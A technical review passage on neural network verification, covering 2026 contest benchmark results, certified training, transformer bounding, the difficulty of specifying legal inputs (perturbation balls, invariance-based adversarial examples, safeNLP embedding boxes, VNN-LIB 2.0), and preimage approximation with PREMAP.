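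Every pixel can vary in the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks. Their networks are convolutional classifiers with residual connections, a standard design, and the largest is almost identical to ResNet-18, which practitioners use. With 100 seconds per query, α,β-CROWN settled 80% of the CIFAR-100 queries and 88.5% of the TinyImageNet ones. So for networks of a few million parameters, a verifier can often decide whether tiny changes to a single photograph can change its predicted class.

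#### Vision transformers

Vision transformers apply the network design behind current language models to images. The two in the contest have at most 76,000 parameters, while VGG-16 has about 1,800 times as many. Their proposers cut them to two and three layers and replaced layer normalisation, a usual operation in transformers, with a simpler one. The networks classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. When each colour value could change by one level out of 256 (ε = 1/255), α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 queries and left 77 undecided.

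Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200, at about one second each, and took first place on this benchmark. That result deserves some suspicion, because the proposers had filtered out nearly all the images for which an attack could find an adversarial example. They warn that the benchmark may therefore not reveal unsound verifiers. A program that always returned "proved", without analyzing the network, would probably have scored just as well. ACT also lost points for ten wrong answers on two other benchmarks. The 123 proofs from α,β-CROWN are the safer figure, though the benchmark cannot confirm those either.

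Parameter count is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify, as the undecided queries show. The transformers in them are tiny, but every pixel can change and, unlike ReLU networks, transformers multiply uncertain quantities together.

#### Traffic signs

Of the contest's benchmarks, the traffic-sign one is closest to Goodfellow and Papernot's original concern. Its three networks are binarised, meaning they round weights, activations or both to −1 or 1 so they can run on cheap, low-power hardware. They correctly classify between 82% and 96% of test images of German road signs. The benchmark uses three images for each network and five values of ε from 1 to 15, apparently measured in colour levels, for a total of 45 queries.

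No tool proved any of them. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36, most within five seconds, and nine remain undecided. Binarised networks are hard for bound propagation because a unit whose sign the bounds don't fix can jump from −1 to 1, however small the perturbation ball is. A ReLU's output changes only slightly when its input does.

At least 36 of the 45 properties are false, so even a better verifier could not prove them. Eight of the nine undecided queries come first in their group of five, so they probably have the smallest ε. These networks misread perturbed signs, and proving robustness would require training different ones.

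### Training networks to be provable

Certified training does this by reducing an upper bound on the loss, a measure of error, over the whole perturbation ball around each example, whereas ordinary training reduces the loss on the example itself. The bound usually comes from interval arithmetic, which is fast enough to run at every training step and gives a bound smooth enough to reduce by gradient descent.

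In the worked network from the previous section, y = p − 2q, and interval arithmetic gives y ≤ 1, which is too weak to prove y ≤ 0.6. Suppose training shrinks the last layer's weights until y = 0.6p − 1.2q. Interval arithmetic now proves y ≤ 0.6, but the true maximum of y has fallen from 0.5 to 0.3. The original maximum already met the 0.6 limit, so the weights shrank only because the bound was loose. In a real classifier, this kind of flattening reduces accuracy.

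Current methods therefore mix two kinds of loss. The six networks that Konstantin Kaulen submitted to the 2026 contest come from a method called MTL-IBP, which minimises

(1 − w) × (loss on an adversarial example) + w × (interval bound on the loss),

where w is between 0 and 1. The first term is what adversarial training uses. It underestimates the worst case, because the attack may miss the worst input. The second term overestimates it. A small w preserves more accuracy but leaves a network that needs a stronger verifier afterwards.

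Kaulen then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. CIFAR-10 contains small colour images in ten classes, such as airplanes and cats, and TinyImageNet has 200 classes. CNN-7 is a convolutional design, and Kaulen also trained a wider version of it.

| Dataset and ε | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
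| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 658 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 1,433 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 134 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 132 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 236 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 401 |

In the first row, the network classified 8,354 of the 10,000 images correctly. For 6,604 of those, α,β-CROWN proved that no change of up to two colour levels per value could alter the class. It timed out on 658 images. Even if the network classified all 658 correctly, at least 1,092 other correctly classified images have an adversarial example within the ball.

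At ε = 2/255, each of the 3,072 colour values can take up to five levels, so each proof covers a ball of up to 5^3,072, or about 10^2,147, images. All 6,604 balls together contain about 10^2,151 of the roughly 10^7,398 possible images of that size. Most of the images outside the balls are static that no classifier has to handle, but nearly every legal input is also outside them. For example, if a passing cloud lowers every value in a certified photograph by three levels, the new photograph lies outside the original photograph's ball.

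A larger ε covers more inputs but lowers accuracy. Networks trained for 8/255 can be certified against changes four times as large as 2/255, though these are still hard for a person to see. They misclassify about 43% of unaltered test images, on a dataset where ordinary training gets well over 90% right. Their certified accuracy is about 35%, so nearly two thirds of the test images have no proof of a correct and stable answer, even though these images are like those in the training set.

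Across the six networks, 2,994 of the 60,000 queries timed out, or 5%, but the rate was 14.33% for the wide network at 2/255. These timeouts leave it unclear whether that network is more robust than the narrower one. Its certified accuracy is 60.28%, compared with 66.04% for the narrower network. But if all its undecided images were robust, the true figure would be 74.61%, while the narrower network could reach 72.62% at most. Kaulen argues that verification has become a bottleneck for certified training, since a more robust network has limited practical value if nobody can prove its robustness in a reasonable time.

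For the contest, Kaulen selected 60 of these queries, of which 18 had timed out and another 18 had taken between 100 and 1,000 seconds. With an average time limit of six minutes per query, α,β-CROWN proved 27, refuted 11 and left 22 undecided. SuperSimple, the deliberately minimal tool, also refuted 11 but proved none. An ordinary attack was therefore enough to find the counterexamples, and α,β-CROWN's more elaborate methods improved only the number of proofs.

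### Classifiers that read text

Text poses a different problem from images. A language model receives a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 50,000^20, or about 10^94, possible prompts of 20 tokens. The number is finite, so a computer could in principle try them all, but at a trillion prompts per second this would take about 10^82 seconds.

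A token also can't be changed slightly, only replaced with another token. A verifier could limit the replacements to synonyms, but a 20-token sentence with five acceptable substitutes for each token would still have 6^20 versions, or about 3.7 quadrillion.

Most verifiers avoid the counting problem by working with embeddings, the lists of numbers that a transformer first converts tokens into. These numbers can vary continuously, so a verifier can draw a perturbation ball around an embedding and use the same kinds of bound as for images. The result is harder to interpret than for images because nearly all the points in the ball correspond to no token. If the ball around "good" contains the embedding of "great", the proof covers that substitution, but if the ball contains no other token's embedding, the proof covers no real sentence except the original.

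#### Bounding attention

Transformers are also harder to bound than ReLU networks, chiefly because of self-attention, which lets each token's representation draw on those of the others. An ordinary layer multiplies uncertain values by fixed weights, which is a linear operation, whereas self-attention multiplies uncertain values by each other. It computes a score for each pair of tokens by multiplying two lists of numbers, one from each token, and adding up the products. It then normalises the scores with an exponential function and uses them in a second round of multiplication. For a 20-token sentence and the 512-number representations common in this research, the first round alone takes about 200,000 products per layer.

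Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, found a way to bound these products more tightly. Take a single product qk, where q and k can each be anything from 0 to 1. The surface z = qk is curved, and a linear method needs a flat plane above it. Two planes fit closely:

- qk ≤ q, which is exact when k = 1 or q = 0
- qk ≤ k, which is exact when q = 1 or k = 0

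An older method, CROWN-BaF, always uses the first kind. The smaller of the two would be a better bound, but it has a crease where q = k, so it is not a plane. Liu and colleagues noticed that the crease has the same shape as the bend in a ReLU:

min(q, k) = q − ReLU(q − k).

Verifiers already know how to handle that. Replacing the ReLU with its lower line, a(q − k), gives

qk ≤ (1 − a)q + ak,

which is valid for every slope a between 0 and 1. With a = 0 this is the first plane and with a = 1 the second, and the values between give planes that neither method had used.

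Using the intermediate planes can turn a false alarm into a proof. Suppose the rest of the network subtracts q/2 and k/2 from the product, and the property is that qk − q/2 − k/2 never exceeds 0.1. The true maximum is 0, so the property holds, but a = 0 and a = 1 both give a bound of 0.5, which is too loose to prove it. Setting a = 0.5 makes all the terms cancel, so the bound is exactly 0 and the property is proved.

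Liu and colleagues built two verifiers on this idea. One chooses a = 0 or a = 1 by a rule like CROWN's, and the other searches for the best slopes by gradient steps, as α-CROWN does. They tested both on ten models that classify reviews as positive or negative. Eight had one to six layers, and the other two were versions of TinyBERT, a compressed four-layer language model. Each of the 1,400 tasks was to find the largest ε for which the classification provably stayed the same while the embedding of one word varied.

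On the one-layer models, the new verifiers did about as well as CROWN-BaF. On the six-layer models, the rule-based verifier certified an ε up to 1.8 times as large as CROWN-BaF's, and the one that searches for slopes certified an ε up to 3.6 times as large. On TinyBERT, the largest improvement was about 2.7 times. Approximation errors accumulate from layer to layer, so tighter bounds on products help more in deeper models. The rule-based verifier sometimes did worse than CROWN-BaF, while the slope-searching verifier did worse only once.

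This is progress on a technical obstacle, but it is far from a guarantee about a language model. The property concerns one word in one sentence, and the model outputs only "positive" or "negative". A ratio between two values of ε also doesn't show that the larger ball contains any synonyms. The models use a simplified form of normalisation that makes them easier to bound. Liu and colleagues describe transformer verification as "at a very early stage".

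### Larger language models

When verifying a model with billions of parameters, memory runs out before the doubling of cases becomes a problem. Bound propagation has to store one coefficient for each combination of hidden unit and input. For 100,000 hidden units and the 150,528 inputs of VGG-16, that is about 15 billion coefficients, or 60 gigabytes at four bytes each, more than twice the memory of the GPUs in the contest. Verifiers can reduce memory use by processing the units in batches, but this takes longer.

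One remedy is to verify a network in parts. *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* presents CoVeNN, a framework that divides a query into a sequence of smaller ones for an existing verifier. The general idea is to prove that the first part's outputs satisfy some condition, then assume that condition when verifying the second part.

In the worked network, the first part computes p and q, and the second computes y = p − 2q. If the condition gives only the ranges of p and q, the second part yields only y ≤ 1, and the proof fails. A better condition is that q ≥ 0 and q ≥ p − 0.5, which both hold for every x in [0, 1]. Then y ≤ p and y ≤ 1 − p, so y can't exceed 0.5. The main difficulty is finding a condition strong enough to be useful and simple enough to prove. CoVeNN looks for one by repeated refinement.

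Another remedy is to use more GPUs. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* borrows two techniques that AI companies use to train models too large for one GPU. Spreading the work makes room for larger networks but doesn't tighten the bounds, so a proof that fails because of approximation errors would still fail.

Researchers have also begun to design shapes specifically for GPT-style models, which generate text. Ladner and colleagues cite *ZonoGPT*, a September 2026 paper by developers of the verifier NeuralSAT, subtitled "Towards an abstract domain for verifying large GPT models". An abstract domain is a family of shapes, such as zonotopes, that a verifier uses to enclose possible values. The contest did not test any GPT-style model. The text classifiers in safeNLP are small networks that take embeddings as input, and the proofs don't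 cover the language model that produces the embeddings.

#### Properties of generated text

Unlike a classifier, a model that writes text produces its output one token at a time. It adds each token to its input and runs again, so a reply of 100 tokens takes 100 runs. It usually picks each token at random, according to probabilities the network computes. A property of the reply therefore has to concern the whole sequence of tokens, and often has to be a statement about probability.

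*Model checking*, an established technique for verifying hardware and software, can express such properties. It explores the states a system can reach and checks a logical formula against them. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) applies it to language models. Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) expresses statements such as "the probability that a forbidden word appears within the next ten tokens is at most 1%".

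For a fixed prompt, the possible replies form a tree that branches at every token. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10^47 possible ten-token replies, so a checker has to prune the tree. If it keeps only the five most likely tokens at each step, about 9.8 million replies (5^10) remain, few enough for a computer to go through.

How much the result guarantees depends on how people run the model. Suppose the five most likely tokens always have a combined probability of 90%. Over ten steps, the replies in the smaller tree account for 0.9^10, or about 35%, of the total probability. If none of them contains the forbidden word, the full model could still produce it with a probability of up to 65%. But some systems restrict the model to its few most likely tokens. If the deployed system uses the same limit of five, the smaller tree contains every reply it can give, and the check is exact.

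Even then, the result holds for only one of the 10^94 possible prompts of 20 tokens. Changing a single word can change all the probabilities, so the checker has to start again. An exact check of this kind resembles a very thorough test of one prompt that replaces sampling over the model's possible replies.

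## Why is it hard to define the inputs a model should handle?

To prove that a classifier reads stop signs correctly, a verifier needs a mathematical description of all the images that show a stop sign, and nobody can write one. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) explain in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* that people use machine learning because they have examples of inputs and outputs but no general algorithm for getting from one to the other.

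Suppose somebody did find a formula that takes the pixel values and returns "true" exactly when the image shows a stop sign. That formula would be a perfect stop-sign detector, and the car could run it instead of the network. So for a recognition task, writing the complete specification is about as hard as solving the task. Many other programs don't have this problem. For example, people who couldn't write a sorting program can still define a sorted list.

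Goodfellow and Papernot treated defining the legal inputs as the first step of verification in 2017, and the usual workaround for that step has changed little since. Cordeiro and colleagues describe it as drawing a small region around each training input and assuming that the network will only meet inputs inside these regions. They say a specification needn't cover other inputs because the network should never encounter them in normal operation. That seems reasonable for a sensor in a sealed machine, but it is less convincing when an attacker chooses the input.

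### Five measurements or thousands of pixels

The ACAS Xu aircraft networks avoid the problem because their inputs, which are the distance between two aircraft, their angles and their speeds, are already the quantities that matter. Engineers who designed the collision-avoidance software could therefore write rules about them. Under one rule, the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the aircraft. To make this rule exact, an engineer only has to choose which angles count as "directly ahead" and set similar ranges for the other inputs.

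The smallest traffic-sign network in the 2026 contest takes 2,700 colour values as input, and none of them represents "octagon" or "red". The value at a given position may belong to the sign in one photograph and to the sky in another, so setting a separate range for each value cannot pick out the images that show a stop sign.

### Why a perturbation ball is a poor substitute

A perturbation ball replaces "every image of a stop sign" with "every image close to this one". Closeness is usually measured by the largest change to any colour value, which often doesn't match how similar the images look to people. If the photograph shifts one pixel to the left, a person would hardly notice, but some pixels along the edges of the white lettering turn from white to red, and their green and blue values may fall by 200 levels out of 255. The shifted photograph is far outside a ball of radius 8/255. A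 ball of radius 200/255 would contain it, but would also contain a plain grey rectangle.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, studied what goes wrong in large balls. An ordinary adversarial example changes the model's answer while the true class stays the same. In an *invariance-based adversarial example*, the true class changes and the model's answer stays the same. Write O(x) for the class that people would give to x. If the model classifies x correctly, then x* is an invariance-based adversarial example when

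- ‖x* − x‖ ≤ ε,
- f(x*) = f(x), and
- O(x*) ≠ O(x), where people can still assign x* to some class.

The last condition rules out unreadable smudges.

The experiments used MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). It was the only image dataset on which researchers had made models robust to large perturbations. For each of 100 test digits, a program searched for the most similar image of a different digit, allowing for small shifts and rotations, and used it to guide a change of at most ε per pixel. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand, in an image editor that enforced the same kind of limit. Forty people then labelled altered and unaltered digits. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the labels agreed on a digit other than the original.

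| ε | Method | Altered digits that people assigned to a new class |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Program | 21% |
| 0.3 | By hand | 26% |
| 0.4 | Program | 37% |
| 0.4 | By hand | 88% |

One of the models they tested had a certified accuracy of 87% at ε = 0.4. On the program's 100 images at that ε, it gave the original label 96% of the time, but its label matched people's only 63% of the time. On the handmade images, its label matched people's 12% of the time. A model unaffected by the alterations would get about the same scores, since people changed their answers on 37% of the program's images and 88% of the handmade ones. The proof behind the 87% is valid, but some certified balls contain images whose label should change. Those images are in G, the certified inputs, but not in C, the correctly handled ones.

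A very stable model can still be badly wrong. Most MNIST pixels are close to 0 or 1, so if none of them changes by more than 0.4, a model that rounds every pixel to 0 or 1 mostly recovers the original digit. A person looking at the same image sees new dark grey strokes and faded old ones, and may read a different digit. Ordinary test accuracy doesn't expose this fault, because MNIST contains almost no images like these.

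#### Why no radius works

Let ε* be the distance from a photograph x of a sign to the nearest image of a different class. If a ball around x has a radius larger than ε*, it contains at least one image of another class, so requiring the model to give the same answer throughout the ball is wrong. A ball with a smaller radius leaves out every valid image of the same sign that is further than ε* from x, such as the photograph shifted by one pixel.

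A better measure of distance would remove the dilemma if it always placed images of the same class closer together than images of different classes. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a measure is as hard as solving the classification task. Someone with the measure and one labelled photograph of each kind of sign could classify any new image by copying the label of the nearest photograph. The label would always be right, because the nearest photograph would always show the same kind of sign.

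The lemma rules out only a perfect measure, so an imperfect one could still be useful. The MNIST results also come from much larger balls than anyone can certify on colour photographs. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which changes of 25/255 reliably fooled people on CIFAR-10, while the certified CIFAR-10 networks described in the previous section used 2/255 and 8/255. At those sizes, the ball's main weakness is probably how little it covers. But Tramèr and colleagues found that small balls can do harm too, since on MNIST even models trained to resist changes below 0.1 did worse on invariance-based examples than a model with no defence.

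Other simple measures have similar problems. One common measure squares the change to each pixel, adds up the squares and takes the square root. By this measure, replacing a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple can be no larger a change than adding random noise that people can't see.

### Camera movements

Researchers have tried to replace the ball with changes that could happen in the world. MetaRoom, one of the benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe, tests networks that name objects in images from a robot's indoor camera. It uses a detailed three-dimensional scan of a scene to compute the image the camera would record at any position. For a small movement along one axis, or a small rotation, it records the lowest and highest value that each pixel takes. Those ranges form a box, and the verifier has to prove that the network names the same object for every image in it. The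 verifier α,β-CROWN proved this for 93 of the 100 queries and refuted it for six.

The movements are tiny, for example 0.00001 metres (a hundredth of a millimetre) either way. Covering one centimetre of travel in one direction would take 500 boxes of that size, and covering a cube with one-centimetre sides would take 125 million. All of those proofs would concern one object in one room under one kind of lighting.

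The use of boxes probably explains much of this. As the camera moves along a line, the images it records depend on one number, its position. The box lets all 5,376 colour values vary independently, so it loses information about how they are related, as interval arithmetic does. Suppose the edge of a white door passes over two neighbouring pixels, so that one brightens as the other darkens. The box also contains the image in which both are bright, which no camera position would produce. As the movement grows, the box includes more of these impossible images, and the network is likely to misclassify some of them. The box is a simplification for the contest, whereas the research behind MetaRoom works directly with the camera's one-dimensional movement.

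### Images from a generative model

A generative model is a network trained to produce images, usually from a short list of numbers. If its images feed into the network being tested, a verifier can treat the two as a single network whose input is that list.

One of the contest's benchmarks does this for a controller that steers an aircraft along a taxiway using a camera. The combined network has four inputs: the aircraft's sideways position, the error in its heading, and two numbers for changes in the surroundings. The verifier must prove that the steering output stays within a margin of a simple linear formula. α,β-CROWN proved 59 of 60 queries and refuted the other. With only four inputs, the verifier can split the input set. A modest change in position can also alter thousands of pixels, which a small perturbation ball doesn't allow. Another benchmark uses a generative model to slant handwritten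 digits, and α,β-CROWN proved 64 of its 72 queries and refuted eight.

These sets look much more like the variation in a model's real inputs. But the proof covers only what the generative model produces, and nobody has proved that it produces every view the camera could record. If the generative model's training photographs contained no snow, the set may contain no snow either.

A generative model may also draw the wrong thing. In a third benchmark, a generative model draws a road scene with a vehicle at a requested distance, and a second network estimates the distance from the picture. The verifier checks that the estimate stays close to the request. α,β-CROWN proved eight of the 21 queries and refuted 12, so in most cases the estimate differs from the request by more than the allowed margin for at least one input. The eight proofs show only that the two networks are consistent with each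 other, because there is no exact rule for measuring the distance to a drawn vehicle.

### Sentences as boxes of vectors

The safeNLP benchmark applies a similar idea to text. It has two small classifiers. One detects when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine, so that a chatbot can admit that it is one. The other detects medical questions, so that a chatbot can avoid giving harmful advice. The method comes from Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, and it turns one sentence into a set of inputs as follows:

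1. Take a sentence that the classifier should recognise, such as "Are you a robot?"
2. Generate variants of it. A program adds typing errors ("Are you a robt?") and changes to words, while a language model called Vicuna rephrases the whole sentence.
3. Convert each variant into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers, with a language model called Sentence-BERT. The benchmark uses 30 numbers per sentence.
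4. For each of the 30 positions in the list, record the lowest and highest number among the variants.

The 30 ranges define a box, and the verifier has to prove that the classifier recognises every point in it. With two numbers per sentence instead of 30, three variants might have the vectors (0.2, 0.7), (0.3, 0.5) and (0.6, 0.6). The box runs from 0.2 to 0.6 in the first dimension and 0.5 to 0.7 in the second. The proof has to cover the corner at (0.6, 0.5), although none of the three sentences has that vector.

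A tighter shape would contain fewer such points. The tightest shape without dents is the convex hull, but the computation needed to construct it grows as p^(m/2) for p points in m dimensions. For seven sentences and 30 dimensions, that is 7^15, or nearly five trillion. Casadio and colleagues instead use boxes, after rotating the data so that the boxes fit more closely.

In the 2026 contest, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each settled all 1,080 safeNLP queries. They proved that 418 boxes contained no counterexamples and found counterexamples in the other 662, or 61%.

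#### What a proved or refuted box means

Neither result translates directly into a claim about sentences, because most points in a box match no text, as with the embeddings of single words, and no procedure turns a point back into a sentence. Casadio and colleagues call this mismatch the embedding gap. A counterexample is a point that the classifier gets wrong, and a user may not be able to type any question that produces it. The 662 refutations therefore don't show that the classifiers misread 662 kinds of question.

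A proved box covers the variants used to build it, but an engineer could have checked those by running the classifier on each one. The proof is useful only if the box also contains sentences that nobody has tried. Casadio and colleagues estimate this by generating more variants and counting how many fall inside. When they drew balls around single sentences, smaller balls were easier to verify but contained fewer new sentences. Boxes built from variants were easier to verify than the balls and contained more new sentences. However, the count depends on the program that writes the variants and can't include phrasings that the program never produces.

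Boxes can also contain sentences that don't belong there. The data includes the question "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" Vicuna rephrased it as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which leaves out the question of whether the chatbot is human. If this sentence falls inside a proved box, the proof guarantees that the classifier misclassifies it, as with the altered digits. Removing such sentences helps, but someone has to notice them first.

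### What specification languages can express

Some gaps in what verifiers proved came from the query language. The contest's format, VNN-LIB, originally allowed conditions only on one input and one output of a single network. Anything more complicated required changes to the network. The taxiway benchmark, for example, compared the steering output with a formula involving the inputs, so its network had an added connection that copied the inputs into the output.

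Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, removed many of these restrictions. A query can now refer to several networks, to a network with several inputs and outputs, and to values inside a network. It can also use the same network twice, which makes it possible to compare the network's answers to two different inputs. To check that f never decreases as its first input grows, an author asks the verifier to find inputs x and x′ such that

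- x₁ ≤ x′₁,
- all their other values are equal, and
- f(x) > f(x′).

If no such pair exists, the property holds for the whole range of inputs the author specified. Global robustness takes the same form. The format also has an exact mathematical meaning, and Roy and colleagues used a proof assistant, a program that checks formal proofs, to check that this meaning is consistent.

Other tools shorten specifications. Cordeiro and colleagues mention a robustness property that takes one line of mathematics but a couple of thousand lines in the old VNN-LIB. *Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries* (Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey, 2024) gives an algorithm for translating a high-level statement into the low-level queries. Vehicle and CAISAR, two languages for writing such statements, can also apply one property to every image in a dataset.

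None of this supplies the rule for stop signs. A VNN-LIB query consists of sums, products and comparisons of numbers, joined by "and" and "or". An author could use these to write down which combinations of pixel values show a stop sign, but nobody knows which ones do. Authors have to manage without that knowledge. For example, Cordeiro and colleagues give a specification in Vehicle that defines a valid image of a handwritten digit as one whose pixels all lie between 0 and 1. Random static meets this condition, so the definition describes X, the set of all possible inputs, rather than L, the set of legal ones.

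Support for several networks offers a possible way around the missing rule. The author could name a second, larger network g and require f to answer "stop" whenever g does. A proof would then show that f recognises every stop sign that g recognises, but also that f answers "stop" whenever g does so by mistake. A detector that flags unusual images has the same limitation if it is also a trained model.

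### Partial specifications

People can often state a property of the right answer without knowing the answer itself. For example, a database estimates how many records a query will match before running it, and some researchers use a neural network for this. Nobody has a formula for the right number, but broadening a query can't reduce the number of matches. The estimate should therefore never fall as the query widens, and a verifier can check this property.

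This rule is part of NN4Sys, a contest benchmark that covers networks that estimate match counts, locate records in a database and choose the quality of streamed video. The benchmark's other properties limit the size of the networks' errors. α,β-CROWN proved all 194 queries. The largest of these networks has 37 million parameters, so partial specifications aren't limited to small examples.

Partial specifications can also expose faults. Collins Aerospace proposed a benchmark on networks that predict how much longer an aircraft component will last, based on its sensor readings. Some properties require the prediction to move in the right direction when the readings change, and others require it to fall in an expected range. The verifier α,β-CROWN proved 45 of the 62 queries and found counterexamples for the other 17. An engineer can act on those counterexamples without a complete theory of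 how components wear out.

Rules can also come from physical laws. In another benchmark, networks predict how to run a power grid at the lowest cost. The prediction has to balance the power flowing in and out of each point and keep every line and generator within its limits. α,β-CROWN proved that violations stayed within the allowed tolerance for 62 of 69 queries and showed that they could exceed it for six.

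There is a strong case for proving such properties, because they can cover untested inputs and don't depend on a definition of every legal input. But they don't rule out every bad network. Like the classifier that always answers "stop", a network that always predicts 1,000 matching records is useless, yet it passes the database test. Combining several partial rules excludes more bad networks, and limiting the error excludes this one, but engineers can set error limits only where they know roughly what the answer should be.

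Partial rules are also harder to find for images and text, because these inputs are not named quantities. Casadio and colleagues describe one attempt for text, by Welbl and colleagues (2020), which requires that a model not become more confident in its answer as words are removed from the input. Checking this rule doesn't require knowing what the sentences mean. But a model that confidently gives the same wrong answer to every version of a sentence can also satisfy it.

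## Can the set of correctly handled inputs be computed?

If somebody supplied the missing specification, the direct way to find C, the set of correctly handled inputs, would be to work backwards from the acceptable outputs to their preimage, which is the set of all inputs that the network maps to an acceptable output. Kwiatkowska and Zhang call this backward analysis. The methods described so far work forwards from a set of inputs.

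For the sign classifier, the first step in computing C is to find the preimage of "stop", which is the set of all images that the network calls a stop sign. This requires only the network's weights. The second step is to keep only the images that really show a stop sign, which requires the specification. Repeating both steps for every other sign and combining the results gives C.

Running the network and checking its output is enough to judge a single input. Preimages help with questions about many inputs at once, such as what share of a region the network handles acceptably and where in that region it fails.

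In the example network, y = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5), the output rises from 0 to 0.5 as x goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls back to 0 at x = 1. If outputs of at least 0.25 are acceptable, the preimage within [0, 1] is [0.25, 0.75], half of the interval.

An exact method finds this set one activation pattern at a time. When the second ReLU is inactive, y = x, so the acceptable inputs run from 0.25 to 0.5. When it is active, y = 1 − x, so they run from 0.5 to 0.75. In a larger network, each pattern of active and inactive ReLUs can contribute its own polytope, a bounded region with flat faces. A network with n ReLUs can have up to 2^n patterns, so *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wang and Kwiatkowska, 2023) approximates the set instead.

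### How PREMAP approximates a preimage

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PREMAP*, developed that work into a program that can approximate a preimage from the inside or the outside. An approximation from the inside, called an under-approximation, contains only inputs with acceptable outputs but may miss some of them. PREMAP builds one as follows:

1. Take a box of inputs and write the acceptable outputs as linear conditions. In one test, a network reads a position on a square grid and names one of four parking lots. For lot 1, the conditions are that its score is at least as high as each of the other three.
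2. For each condition, compute a CROWN-style lower bound on the margin, as a linear function of the input. Wherever all these bounds are at least zero, the output is provably acceptable. Those inputs form a polytope.
3. Adjust the slopes of the bounds by gradient steps to enlarge the polytope.
4. Split the box in two, either at the midpoint of one input's range or on the state of one ReLU, and repeat the process on each part. The next part to split is the one where the polytope seems to miss most of the true preimage.
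5. Stop when the polytopes reach a target volume or the program reaches its limit on the number of splits.

The polytopes don't overlap, so their volumes can be added. A user can also stop the program at any time and keep what it has proved.

On the worked network, the first polytope is empty. The lower bound on y uses the upper line for q, the second ReLU. That line is 0.5x, so the bound is y ≥ x − 2(0.5x) = 0, which never reaches 0.25. Zhang and colleagues often saw empty polytopes in early rounds, so their program scores possible splits partly by how close the bounds come to being satisfied. Splitting [0, 1] at 0.5 settles the state of q in both halves and gives the exact preimage.

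A split at 0.6 would work less well. On [0.6, 1], q is active and the polytope is [0.6, 0.75]. On [0, 0.6], q is still undecided, and its upper line is x/6. The bound is then y ≥ 2x/3, which reaches 0.25 at x = 0.375. Together the two polytopes cover [0.375, 0.75]. They miss the acceptable inputs between 0.25 and 0.375, but they prove that at least 37.5% of [0, 1] is acceptable.

Upper bounds on y can exclude inputs in the same way. If q's lower line has slope a = 1, the bound is y ≤ 1 − x, so no input above 0.75 is acceptable. If a = 0, the bound is y ≤ x, which excludes every input below 0.25.

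### What PREMAP could handle

The table gives results for under-approximations, using the largest input region tested for the control tasks. Coverage, which Zhang and colleagues estimated from random samples, is the share of the true preimage that the polytopes contain. The target coverage was 90% for the first two rows and 75% for the rest.

| Task | Inputs | Hidden ReLUs | Polytopes | Coverage | Time |
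|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a parking lot | 2 | 20 | 4 | 94.5% | 1 s |
| Vertical collision avoidance (VCAS) | 4, one of them fixed | 21 | 15 | 90.8% | 11 s |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 4 | 128 | 66 | 75.5% | 31 s |
| Landing a simulated moon lander | 8 | 128 | 97 | 75.1% | 76 s |
| Rejoining a lead aircraft | 8 | 512 | 677 | 75.0% | 590 s |
| Handwritten digits, ε = 0.06 | 784 | 600 | 2 | 100% | 3 s |
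| Handwritten digits, ε = 0.09 | 784 | 600 | 563 | 75.1% | 366 s |

An exact method by Kyle Matoba and François Fleuret took about 53 minutes on the parking network and an hour and 46 minutes on the VCAS ones, on average. It couldn't handle the larger controllers.

The digit results cover only a perturbation ball around one image, though with 784 inputs they look the most impressive. The task also quickly becomes harder as the ball grows. Raising ε from 0.06 to 0.07, which multiplies the ball's volume by up to about 10^52, increased the number of polytopes needed from 2 to 40. When the pixels in a four-by-four patch at the centre could take any value, PREMAP covered only 43% of the preimage after more than eight minutes.

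PREMAP is useful when an ordinary verifier can show only that a property is false. In one test with the pole and cart, α,β-CROWN reported after seven seconds that the property was false. PREMAP took under four seconds to find two polytopes that contained about 95% of the inputs with acceptable outputs.

### "At least a proportion p of the volume"

With an under-approximation, a verifier can prove a weaker property when the usual one fails. For an input region I and a set of acceptable outputs O, the property is

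volume of {x in I : f(x) is in O} ≥ p × volume of I.

In a test on VCAS, the input region I contained encounters in which the intruder was below the aircraft and descending while the aircraft climbed. The correct advice was "clear of conflict", and the required proportion p was 0.9. PREMAP proved in under six seconds that the network gives this advice on at least 90.8% of the region. It also reached 90.0% for a pole-balancing scenario in 12 seconds and for a moon-landing scenario in about seven minutes. The remaining inputs aren't necessarily failures, since the under-approximation may have missed inputs that the network handles correctly.

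Zhang and colleagues prove their method sound assuming exact volumes, but their pseudocode uses estimates. Every input in each polytope is still proved to have an acceptable output. But confirming that a result of 90.0% meets a 90% threshold requires an exact volume, which takes a lot of computation. Similarly, in a digit test where α,β-CROWN was inconclusive, PREMAP's two polytopes covered 100% of the ball "up to sampling error". An uncovered region small enough for the samples to miss could still contain an adversarial example.

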